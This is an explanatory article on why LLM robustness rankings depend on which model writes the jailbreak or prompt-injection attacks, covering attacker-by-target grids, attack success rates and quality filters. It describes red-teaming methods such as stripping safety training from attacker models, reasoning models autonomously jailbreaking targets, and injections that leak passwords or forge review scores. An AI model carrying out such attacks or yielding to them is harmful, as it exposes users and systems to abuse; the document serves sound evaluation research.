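# Comparing language models' robustness when different models write the attacks: quality filtering, matching and reporting

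## How robustness rankings come to depend on the model that writes the attacks

A language model is robust if it keeps behaving as it should when someone words an input to make it fail. In safety work, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" to mean a model's ability to stay aligned and safe despite such adversarial inputs. A robustness ranking orders models by how well they withstand these inputs.

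*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against each model. It estimated the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI adds that these estimates apply to an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit. Every ranking of this kind has the same limitation, because a model's score depends on the attacks used to test it. Many evaluators now have a language model write those attacks, so the score also depends on how well that model writes them.

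### The three roles and the two kinds of test

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, describe the three roles in such a test. The target is the model whose robustness the evaluator wants to measure. The attacker rewrites a base prompt, the original question or request, to make the target fail. The judge reads the target's response and decides whether the attack worked. One model can fill more than one role. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to act as attackers, and an evaluator could mistake such a refusal for robustness in the target. Panfilov and colleagues therefore first removed the safety training from the open models they used as attackers.

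Evaluators run two kinds of test. In a classification test, the target gives a text one of a few labels, and the attacker rewords the text without changing which label is correct. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from film reviews. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly labelled the sentence "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did" as negative. With "simply" inserted before "felt", it answered "positive". A reader would still call the review negative, so the attack succeeded.

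In a jailbreak test, the base prompt is a harmful request that the target should refuse. The attacker rewords it, perhaps by setting it in a story or supplying a professional excuse, and the target should refuse the new version too. Responses are harder to judge than in a classification test, where each one either matches the correct label or doesn't. A response to a reworded harmful request may refuse in its first line and comply in its fifth, so a person, a keyword rule or another model has to score it.

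The usual summary of either test is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form, with one attack and one response per base prompt:

ASR = (base prompts on which the judge counts the attack as successful) ÷ (base prompts tested)

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests into a science-fiction template and gave them to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One of their judges counted 16 successes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 32%. Researchers read a lower ASR as greater robustness. Classification studies often restrict which inputs they count. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude every sentence that the target model mislabelled before the attack, because the attack can't have caused those errors.

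The rate's name is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it measures the share of goals achieved, where a goal is normally one base prompt, and does not directly measure the share of attacks that worked. An attacker that needs twenty tries to achieve a goal can score the same as one that needs a single try. Two equally safe systems can therefore get different rates if the number of tries or the judge's mistakes differ between them. The attacker's identity is a separate problem, which would remain even if every target got the same number of tries and a perfect judge.

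### Who attacks whom

An evaluator with several targets has to decide where each one's attacks come from. The simplest option is to have each target attack itself, as in PromptAttack, the method built by Xu and colleagues. They give the model a sentence and its correct label, then ask it to write a new sentence that has the same meaning but that it will itself misclassify. The prompt also includes one of nine editing instructions, such as replacing at most two words with synonyms. Xu and colleagues argued that AdvGLUE, the existing collection of adversarial sentences, could not properly measure a newer model's robustness because it was built by attacking an older family of language models. Their results gave this some support, since GPT-3.5's average ASR was 25.51% on AdvGLUE and 48.34% under its own attacks. However, when a target writes its own attacks, its robustness score also depends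 on how well it writes them, and writing them badly improves the score by making the test easier.

Alternatively, one attacker model can attack every target. The writer is then constant, but the prompts often differ between targets because many methods let the attacker read each target's refusals and revise accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues used Vicuna-13B for one attack on all three of their targets and Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, for another. For a third attack, they had each target rewrite its own prompts. All of these results appear in one table, where only some rows compare the targets under a common attacker.

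The remaining design gives one fixed attack set to all targets, so differences between prompts can't explain differences between targets. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, applied twelve known jailbreak techniques to 264 base prompts and tested eight open-weight systems on the results. Identical prompts still aren't guaranteed to be equally hard for every target. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including genuine robustness and a failure to interpret the transformed prompts at all.

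Evaluators can also change designs unintentionally. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ranked Fable 5 as the most robust of three Anthropic models (2.72%), followed by Opus 4.8 (5.76%) and the newest, Fable 5.1 (8.19%), with 15,652 attempts against each. In the first campaign, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When Fable 5.1 arrived some months later, that attacker was no longer the strongest available, and Franco replaced it with a newer Qwen3.8 model. Franco therefore describes the comparison between the two Fable models as one between pairs of target and attacker.

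Franco doubts that the change of attacker explains the gap, arguing that a stronger attacker should raise success about equally under every method. Instead, the gap was far larger for a single persuasive rewording (0.42% against 7.63%) than for a search in which the attacker tries many versions (5.02% against 8.75%). This argument is not very convincing, because a single rewording depends on the writer's skill, while a search gives a weak writer more chances. A better writer might therefore produce roughly the same uneven gap. Franco's other observation is stronger evidence. Under the search, the newer model did better on child-safety requests, which a stronger attacker would be unlikely to cause, so the target itself had changed in some respects. Only a rerun of Fable 5 under the newer attacker could show how much of the overall gap comes from the target and how much from the attacker, and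 Franco had not run one.

### What poor attacks do to a score

Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *SelfPrompt* that adversarial prompts written by different models vary in quality, and that this makes the models' robustness scores hard to compare. In their method, as in PromptAttack, each target model writes its own attacks. It takes simple factual sentences, such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic", and rewrites each one to mislead itself. It then classifies the result as true, as containing a wrong entity or as containing a wrong predicate (the relation between the entities).

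Suppose that models A and B are equally robust. Each mislabels 40% of well-made adversarial sentences and no garbled ones, such as the original sentence with a few stray symbols after it. Each model writes attacks against itself, one for each of 100 base sentences. A produces 90 well-made attacks and 10 garbled ones, while B produces 50 of each.

| | Well-made attacks | Garbled attacks | Successes | ASR |
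|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 36 | 36% |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20% |

B looks almost twice as robust as A. If the two models exchanged attack sets, they would exchange scores as well.

Something close to this happened to Xu and colleagues. In one version of PromptAttack, they added five worked examples to the instructions, each showing an original sentence, an arrow and an altered sentence. GPT-3.5 wrote stronger attacks with the examples, and its ASR against itself rose from 42.54% to 48.34%. Llama2-7B, a much smaller model from Meta, copied the format instead and produced pairs of sentences joined by a meaningless arrow. An automatic filter replaced many of these with the unaltered sentence, and Llama2-7B's ASR against itself fell from 50.82% to 40.08%. GPT-3.5 therefore appears more robust than Llama2-7B without the examples and less robust with them, though neither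 target had changed. When Xu and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on the attacks that GPT-3.5 had written, the ASR was 64.91%, so the 40.08% seems to reflect Llama2-7B's bad attack writing more than its resistance.

The same problem can arise when an algorithm, rather than a language model, writes the attacks. Beyer and colleagues describe algorithms that search for a prompt that makes the target open its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". A model that would naturally use different words to agree is harder to push into that phrase, so it appears more robust than it is.

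Pei and colleagues address this problem with a quality filter. It scores each rewritten sentence for fluency and for closeness in meaning to the original, and discards any sentence that scores too low on either. They argue that the remaining sentences are of comparable quality whichever model wrote them, and that the robustness scores are therefore comparable too.

Unequal standards for what counts as an acceptable attack can reverse a ranking. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared two synonym-substitution attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Earlier work had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, which also allowed substitute words to differ more in meaning from the originals. Once Morris and colleagues imposed the same limits on meaning change for both attacks, GeneticAttack's way of searching for substitutes was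 more successful. They ranked attacks, whereas Pei and colleagues rank targets, but the same reason for holding attack quality constant applies.

### Four things that "quality" can mean

Whether a filter solves the problem depends on what "quality" covers. The word tends to run together four properties that can come apart.

Fluency is how natural a prompt reads, and evaluators usually score it by how well a language model predicts the text. Morris and colleagues illustrate a lapse in fluency with "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?", which is ungrammatical but keeps its meaning. An unnatural attack can still work. Xu and colleagues changed GPT-3.5's classification of a favourable film review from positive to negative by adding the meaningless handle "@kjdjq2" at the end.

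Fidelity is an automatic score of how close the new prompt is in meaning to the base prompt. Evaluators hope it tracks validity, which is whether the new prompt actually keeps the correct answer or, in a jailbreak test, the harmful intent. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study with 378 participants, defines an altered text as valid if people perceive the same relevant meaning in it as in the original. It treats naturalness, the impression that a human wrote the text, separately.

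Changing "logic" to "opera" in the Turing sentence produces a fluent sentence that differs from the original by one word, so a similarity score may stay high. But the correct label is now "wrong entity". If the target gives that answer, it is right, but the scorer still uses "true" as the correct label and records a successful attack. Even a paraphrase that preserves the meaning can be invalid. Morris and colleagues give the hypothetical example of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In a jailbreak test, the corresponding problem is a rewording so mild that it no longer asks for anything harmful, so a helpful answer to it is not a failure by the target.

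Attack strength is how often an attack set succeeds against a fixed group of models, regardless of how fluent or faithful the attacks are. For example, "Alan Turing works in the area of logic" is fluent, faithful and valid, but would probably not fool any model. Strength varies a lot even when the writer and the target stay the same. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 against itself, swapping in synonyms succeeded 3.23% of the time on average, and adding a random handle succeeded 13.70% of the time. Strength also varies between writers. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models tend to be better attackers.

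A filter for fluency and fidelity does not measure how strong an attack is. Suppose it removes every garbled sentence in the invented case, but B's 50 remaining attacks are all synonym swaps that would fool either model 10% of the time. B then fails on 10% of its remaining attacks and A on 40% of its own, although the two models are still equally robust.

Pei and colleagues' own results raise this doubt. On general-knowledge sentences in one of their setups, GPT-4o-mini labelled 60.3% correctly before the attack and 61.2% after it, while the larger GPT-4o dropped from 58.3% to 43.2%. Pei and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini is more robust because OpenAI released it later and had made improvements by then. They may be right, but each model faced only the sentences it had written itself, and GPT-4o may simply have written more misleading ones. All of those sentences had passed the filter,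 so passing the filter doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing each model on the other's sentences could distinguish between them.

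## Testing whether the attacker model changes the result

Testing GPT-4o on the sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and GPT-4o-mini on GPT-4o's, would complete the smallest attacker-by-target grid, with two attackers, two targets and four attack success rates (ASRs). An evaluator can build the same grid with any number of models by having every attacker write attacks for every target and recording the ASR for each pair. With attackers as rows and targets as columns, each row compares the targets under one attacker, and each column compares the attackers against one target. A self-generated design fills in only the diagonal, where each model faces its own attacks.

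The cells are comparable only if everything except the two models stays the same, including the base prompts, the number of attempts and the judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing only the judge or the number of attempts can reorder results.

### How a weak attacker can pass for a robust target

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a three-by-three grid of attackers and targets. They tested for prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the target has to process, such as an invoice or an author's reply to reviewers. Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking and poses the same measurement problem. Each pair of models met in 105 battles, five on each of 21 tasks, and the attacker had up to 15 rounds per battle to find a text that worked.

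| Attacker | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 12.1% |
| Average | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

None of the three attackers succeeded more often against Opus than against GPT-5.4. But if each model had attacked only itself, GPT-5.4 would have ranked as the most robust, with an ASR of 6.7%, and Opus second, with more than twice that rate. GPT-5.4 would have ranked first mainly because it was the weakest of the three attackers.

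A standard way to separate these influences is to treat each cell as a sum:

ASR of attacker *i* against target *j* = overall average + attacker effect *i* + target effect *j* + interaction *ij*

The attacker effect, or attacker main effect, is how far an attacker's average success lies above or below the overall average. The target effect is the same difference for the average success of attacks against a target. The interaction is the remainder, or how much better or worse an attacker does against a particular target than we would expect from their two averages.

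When two targets face the same attacker, the attacker's effect is in both scores and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. A stronger attacker raises the scores of all targets without changing their order. The effect doesn't cancel on the diagonal, where each model attacks itself. Opus's self-attack rate is 7.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's. Opus's greater strength as an attacker adds 11.4 points to that difference, while its slightly greater resistance as a target subtracts 1.6 and the interaction subtracts 2.2. Ranking these two models by self-attack would therefore have mostly reflected how well they write attacks, and would have placed the better attacker lower.

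The column averages don't support the opposite ranking either. Jain and colleagues tested the difference between Opus (7.9%) and GPT-5.4 (9.5%) and found that chance could easily produce it (p = 0.57). The results are best read as a tie between those two models, with Gemini behind.

Using the same attacker for every target prevents an attacker main effect from changing the ranking, but the scores still can't be compared with scores from a different attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a simulated cyber-defence benchmark, reports that one trained defender scored −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against another (lower is worse). If a leaderboard took one defender's score from the first test and another defender's from the second, the gap between them could be due entirely to the attackers.

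### When the order of the targets depends on the attacker

In a full grid, only an interaction can make one attacker rank the targets differently from another. This can happen when attackers are good at different tactics and targets are vulnerable to different ones. Jain and colleagues' results show both differences. Opus got a code reviewer to approve its sample in 13 of 15 battles but never got a game merchant to give goods away. GPT-5.4 never got the code reviewer's approval but got the merchant to give goods away in 8 of 15 battles. GPT-5.4 was therefore the weaker attacker on average, but not at every task.

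The targets had specialised weaknesses too. In a follow-up with 20 battles per pair, Opus often leaked a password belonging to a previous user, and Gemini often accepted a forged change to a paper's review scores. Adding the two tasks together gives an order that depends on who attacks:

| Attacker | Successes against Opus 4.6 | Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
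| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

Gemini looks like the safer model when GPT-5.4 attacks and the less safe one when Gemini attacks. GPT-5.4's attacks with the forged review scores failed in all 20 battles against Gemini, while Gemini succeeded against itself in 15 of 20. The samples are too small to establish that the ranking reverses, and Jain and colleagues chose these tasks because the first round had already shown large gaps on them. The results still show how a reversal could happen, since an evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have seen no sign of Gemini's weakness.

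Against each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, which is a good reason to use several attackers even when the evaluator wants only one score per target. The three attackers also used three times as many battles, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

A model might also be unusually good at attacking itself, and a test can be biased against the model used to build it. Either effect would appear in the grid as a positive interaction on the diagonal. All three models in Jain and colleagues' grid were slightly more successful at attacking themselves than their averages predict, but the excess ranges from one to about six battles out of 105.

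### Separating an interaction from noise

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, give a more recent grid from Google DeepMind. They tested four Gemini models as attackers against seven targets, on 100 prompt-injection scenarios with up to 150 queries to the target in each. They report the share of scenarios in which the target resisted. Turned round into success rates, the results for the four Gemini targets are:

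| Attacker | 3.6 Flash as target | 3.7 Flash as target | 3.8 Flash as target | 4 Argon as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 69% | 66% | 13% |

When each model attacks itself, the attack success rate is 18% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 13% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the two look almost equally robust. When Argon attacks both, the rates are 69% and 13%. The self-attack scores rank the two models correctly but show a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 56.

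Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash swap places in the robustness ranking depending on the attacker. The two older attackers succeed slightly less often against 3.7 Flash, and the two newer ones slightly less often against 3.8 Flash. These differences are only three to five points, so they may be noise rather than an interaction between attacker and target. With 100 scenarios per cell and success rates around 25%, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about six points if the scenarios are independent. Kurakin and colleagues also report two different success rates for 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash, 89% in this grid and 83% in a later comparison with what appears to be the same setup.

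Counting how often rows cross is a poor test, because chance alone can produce many crossings. *Peer Pressure* (2026), a study that trained populations of attackers and defenders for code security, found that neither model dominated the other in 14 of 15 pairs, but randomly reshuffling the data gave about the same number. The study instead split the grid into main effects and interaction, then compared the variance of the interaction with the variance expected from chance, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a cell with true success rate *p* and *n* attempts. With 120 attempts per cell, the interaction variance was six times the chance level, so some attackers really were unusually effective against particular defenders.

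A similar calculation on Jain and colleagues' three-by-three grid gives an interaction variance about twice the level expected by chance, but with only nine cells this is weak evidence of an interaction. An evaluator who wants to measure the interaction needs more attempts per cell, more models or both, and should repeat at least some cells to see how much their results vary between runs.

The size of an interaction between attacker and target also depends on the scale used to measure it. When Argon replaces 3.8 Flash as the attacker, attack success rises by 39 points against both 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but by only 8 against 3.6 Flash. This is a large interaction in percentage points, but attacks on 3.6 Flash already succeeded 89% of the time, so their success rate had little room to rise. Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, take this limit into account. The stronger attacker multiplies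 the odds of success by about five against each of the first two targets and by about four against the third, which is close to an attacker main effect with no interaction. Only an interaction that changes the order of the targets remains under every such change of scale, so that is the kind to look for when the purpose is a ranking.

Changing the scale doesn't help with Argon's column, because three of the four attackers never succeeded against it. Their results couldn't have distinguished Argon from a model twice as robust. Part of the problem was that the attackers couldn't see the target's reasoning. When Kurakin and colleagues let 3.8 Flash read it, 3.8 Flash's success rate against Argon rose from 0% to 8%. Weak attackers can therefore agree perfectly on a ranking and still miss differences among the most robust targets, so at least one attacker has to be strong enough to succeed against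 the most robust target some of the time.

### Capability as a predictor of attack success

Running every attacker against every target is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which attackers will be strong. Panfilov and colleagues (first posted May 2025, revised February 2026) looked for a rule that predicts this, using a much larger grid of 22 attackers and 29 targets, with more than 600 pairs. The attackers used four jailbreak methods that imitate human testers on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. For each request, they took the best of up to 25 attempts. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

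The paper reports a strong correlation between an attacker's capability and its success, given as 0.84 in one place and 0.88 in another. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attack success was especially associated with high scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which would make sense if jailbreaking by conversation depends on persuasion.

Panfilov and colleagues summarise the relationship with a curve. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which turns a rate between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. For the median fit:

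ln(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

The capability gap here is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, with both scores in log-odds. If the target answers 62% of the exam correctly, its log-odds are ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38), or about 0.49. An attacker with the same score has a gap of zero, so the right-hand side is −0.79 and the predicted ASR is about 31%. An attacker that scores 40% has log-odds of about −0.41, which gives a gap of −0.90, a right-hand side of about −2.34 and a predicted ASR of about 9%. For an attacker that scores 80%, the predicted ASR is about 68%. The same target could therefore get an ASR of 9%, 31% or 68%, depending on which of these three plausible attackers the evaluator picked.

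When a model attacks itself, the gap is always zero, so the curve predicts 31% for every model. Under a common attacker, it predicts that more capable targets will do better. An evaluator could see this as an advantage of self-attack, since it compares every model with an opponent of its own level and leaves only the resistance that general capability doesn't explain. That resistance is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show how often a given attacker would break each model. The comparison also works only if exam scores are a good guide to attack strength within each model.

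If every target's curve had the same slope, the attacker's capability would have only a main effect on the log-odds of attack success, and every attacker would rank the targets in the same order. If the slopes differ, the curves can cross. A target with a steep slope would then look relatively safe under weak attackers and relatively unsafe under strong ones, so a ranking made with last year's attacker might not hold for this year's.

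Some targets lie well off the general trend, and Panfilov and colleagues caution against using the trend to compare model families. Developers differ in how they train for safety, and an exam score doesn't measure that. For example, the three open-weight targets in Kurakin and colleagues' grid (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) do well on standard capability tests, but all four Gemini attackers broke each of them in at least 91% of scenarios. The three weaker attackers broke Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30% of scenarios or fewer. A general capability gap can't explain a difference that large between targets facing the same attackers.

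Attackers' success rates are less closely tied to their skill at exploiting software than the high correlation might suggest. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attackers' success rates with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and concluded that the two largely rise together. Most of that pattern comes from Argon, which leads by a wide margin on both. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2, yet their success rates differed by no more than two points against each of two Gemini targets.

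The benefit of using a larger attacker can also level off. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tested attempts to manipulate how a language model ranks web content. Moving from an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 8 billion raised the average ranking gain from 0.017 to 0.053, but a 14-billion-parameter attacker did no better (0.051). This task is very different from jailbreaking, so the result doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues. It suggests that the benefit of a larger attacker depends on how much skill the attack requires, and that an evaluator should measure an attacker's strength on the task before relying on its size or exam results.

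### Attackers that refuse to attack

Refusals by the attacker are a confounder because they can also lower the ASR. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusal from their open attackers, but evaluators who use a commercial model as the attacker usually can't.

The effect can be large. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of 100 harmful goals, depending on the target. When an evaluator counts the remaining goals as failed attacks, the ASR is a product:

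ASR = share of base prompts with a usable attack × share of those on which the attack succeeds

With a usable attack for 21% of goals, the ASR can't exceed 21%, even against a target with no safeguards at all.

Some attackers begin the task and then abandon it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a response with the maximum harm score on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often announced its strategy to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. It is a large model, and lack of capability doesn't seem to be the main reason for its low result. The targets refused 2,003 times when Qwen3 was the attacker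 and 1,014 times when Grok 3 Mini was. Testing with Qwen3 alone would have made the targets look much safer than they were.

Those four percentages also show how summarizing a grid can mislead. They appear to count a request as achieved if any of the nine targets gave a maximally harmful answer, so one weak target can supply nearly all of an attacker's successes. Across the four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to about 3%. An attacker's total is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against robust targets, and a strong attacker matters most when ranking those.

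DeepSeek-R1 often identified that a jailbreak had succeeded and then stopped on ethical grounds, while Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more. DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum score on a larger share of requests, but Grok 3 Mini had the higher average harm score over all turns (2.19 against 1.85), so which model counts as the stronger attacker depends on the measure used.

In an attacker-by-target grid, an attacker that refuses equally often against every target has lower success across its whole row, which looks like an ordinary attacker main effect. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's own refusals limit what it can find, so GPT-5.4's low success in their grid may reflect refusals as well as lack of skill. Refusals that depend on the target's replies or the subject of the request can also create an interaction. The problem is worse in a self-generated design, because safety training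 makes the same model more likely to refuse both to write the attack and to answer it, and both kinds of refusal lower the ASR. An evaluator can separate the two by recording, for every cell, how many base prompts received a usable attack and how many of those attacks succeeded.

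## Filtering for fluency and closeness in meaning

Even with refusals counted separately, some of the attacks that an attacker model does write will be garbled or will have strayed from the base prompt's meaning. The usual remedy is a quality filter like the one in SelfPrompt, Pei and colleagues' method of having each target model attack itself.

### From a stored fact to an adversarial sentence

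SelfPrompt starts with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). Pei and colleagues used T-REx for general knowledge, UMLS for medicine and WikiBio for biology. Each triplet goes through four steps.

1. A program gives the triplet one of three labels at random. If the label is "true", the triplet stays as it is. If the label is "entity error", the program puts in a wrong subject or object, such as Richard Wagner in place of Alan Turing. If it is "predicate error", the program puts in a wrong relation, such as a position on a sports team.
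2. The triplet becomes a sentence. Either the program fills in a template ("[X] works in the field of [Y]") or the target model writes the sentence itself.
3. The target model receives the triplet, the sentence and the correct label. It rewrites the sentence to keep the meaning but draw a wrong label, sometimes with the help of five worked examples.
4. The filter scores the new sentence for fluency and for fidelity to the sentence from step 2. It keeps the new sentence only if both scores are above their thresholds.

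The target model then classifies the original and rewritten sentences. Pei and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial sentences for each model, knowledge graph and set-up.

When the target model also writes the sentence in step 2, the filter compares two sentences from the same model. A model that starts from a clumsy sentence and stays close to it gets a high fidelity score, so a fidelity threshold can't show that two models' attacks started from equally clear sentences.

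### Scoring fluency

The fluency score depends on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

perplexity = e^(average over the tokens of −ln(probability the model gave to that token))

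Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.02. The text's perplexity is about 8, meaning the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random strings.

Pei and colleagues turn perplexity into a score between 0 and 1:

fluency = (1 − e^(−5/L)) ÷ (1 − e^(−5)), where L = ln(perplexity + e − 1)

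A perfectly predictable sentence has a perplexity of 1 and a fluency of 1. A perplexity of 20 gives a fluency of 0.81, a perplexity of 200 gives 0.61, and a perplexity of 1,000 still gives 0.52. The threshold is 0.69, so a sentence passes if its perplexity is below about 74.

This translation assumes that the formula averages over tokens, but the paper's appendix defines the loss (the exponent in the perplexity formula) as a sum. With a sum, the threshold would depend heavily on sentence length. An eight-token sentence would pass only if its ordinary perplexity were below about 1.7, and a sixteen-token sentence only if it were below about 1.3. Hardly any natural sentence is that predictable, so Pei and colleagues probably used the average and wrote the formula down wrongly. Anyone who wants to reproduce the filter would have to ask them which they used.

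### Scoring fidelity

The fidelity score uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. We can treat each list as an arrow in space and measure the angle between two arrows. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

cosine similarity of **a** and **b** = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

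It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Pei and colleagues rescale the result, *c*, as follows:

fidelity = (e^(5*c*) − e^(−5)) ÷ (e^5 − e^(−5))

A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a fidelity of 0.78, and one of 0.80 gives only 0.37. The fidelity threshold of 0.60 is therefore stricter than it sounds, since it requires a cosine similarity above about 0.90.

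Neither rescaling affects which sentences pass, because a lower perplexity always means a higher fluency score and a higher cosine similarity always means a higher fidelity score. The filter is equivalent to setting a maximum perplexity of 74 and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.90. These limits are hard to interpret without knowing which models computed the perplexity and similarity. Some embedding models give nearly all pairs of sentences a high cosine similarity, so 0.90 could be strict with one model and lax with another.

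### How the thresholds came about, and what is missing

To choose the thresholds, Pei and colleagues sampled 500 sentences per round, written by various models from the different knowledge graphs, and drew box plots showing the median and spread of the scores. Fluency varied mainly with the subject domain, and fidelity mainly with the model that had written the sentences. They concluded that both scores were suitable for filtering and chose thresholds of 0.69 and 0.60, but they give no rule for deriving these numbers from the plots.

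The box plots suggest that the fluency threshold does little to even out differences between good and poor attack writers, which is the filter's purpose. If fluency depends mostly on the subject, the threshold will mostly sort sentences by subject. The fidelity threshold is more relevant because the models did differ in fidelity. But it probably rejects many more sentences from some models than from others, and Pei and colleagues do not report rejection rates. Every model ends up with 1,000 accepted sentences, whether it needed 1,100 drafts or 5,000.

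They also don't report the ranking without the filter, so readers can't tell whether filtering changed the order of the models. Their evidence for the method is indirect. They expected larger models to be more robust than smaller ones from the same family, at least on general knowledge, and their scores for Google's Gemma2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 models fit this pattern. Unfiltered scores might have fitted it just as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini don't fit the pattern in any of the four set-ups on the general-knowledge graph.

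The paper also doesn't say which models compute the perplexity and the embeddings. If each target model scored its own sentences, the limit of 74 would be stricter for some targets than for others, because models that predict text better assign lower perplexities. More likely, the same separate models scored every target's sentences. The question matters because in the same group's previous method, *KGPA* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the language model scored its own rewritten sentences. It gave each one a combined score for quality and similarity, from −1 to 1, and a sentence usually needed at least 0.92 to pass. A model that gave its own sentences overly high scores would let more bad attacks through. Replacing the combined score with two computed ones was an improvement, provided that the same scorers were used for every target.

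### Limiting the number of changed words

Xu and colleagues' PromptAttack filter limits how much a sentence's wording and meaning may change, but it does not score fluency. Attacks that edit characters or words may change at most 15% of the words in the original. Attacks that reword or extend the whole sentence have no such limit. Every attack must also reach a minimum BERTScore. If a sentence fails, the filter replaces it with the unaltered original.

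BERTScore compares two sentences word by word. A language model (here RoBERTa-large, an older model that reads text but doesn't write it) gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each word in the original, the program finds the most similar word in the new sentence, and it averages these similarities to get *p*. It then does the same in the other direction, starting from each word in the new sentence, to get *q*. The score combines the two averages:

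BERTScore = 2*pq* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

*p* falls if the rewriting drops something, and *q* falls if it adds something. If every word of a four-word sentence finds a match of 0.98 and the attacker adds a meaningless fifth word whose best match is 0.60, then *p* is 0.98, *q* is about 0.90, and the BERTScore is about 0.94. In a nineteen-word sentence, the same addition gives about 0.97. Any single change lowers the score less in a longer sentence, even an added "not" that reverses the meaning.

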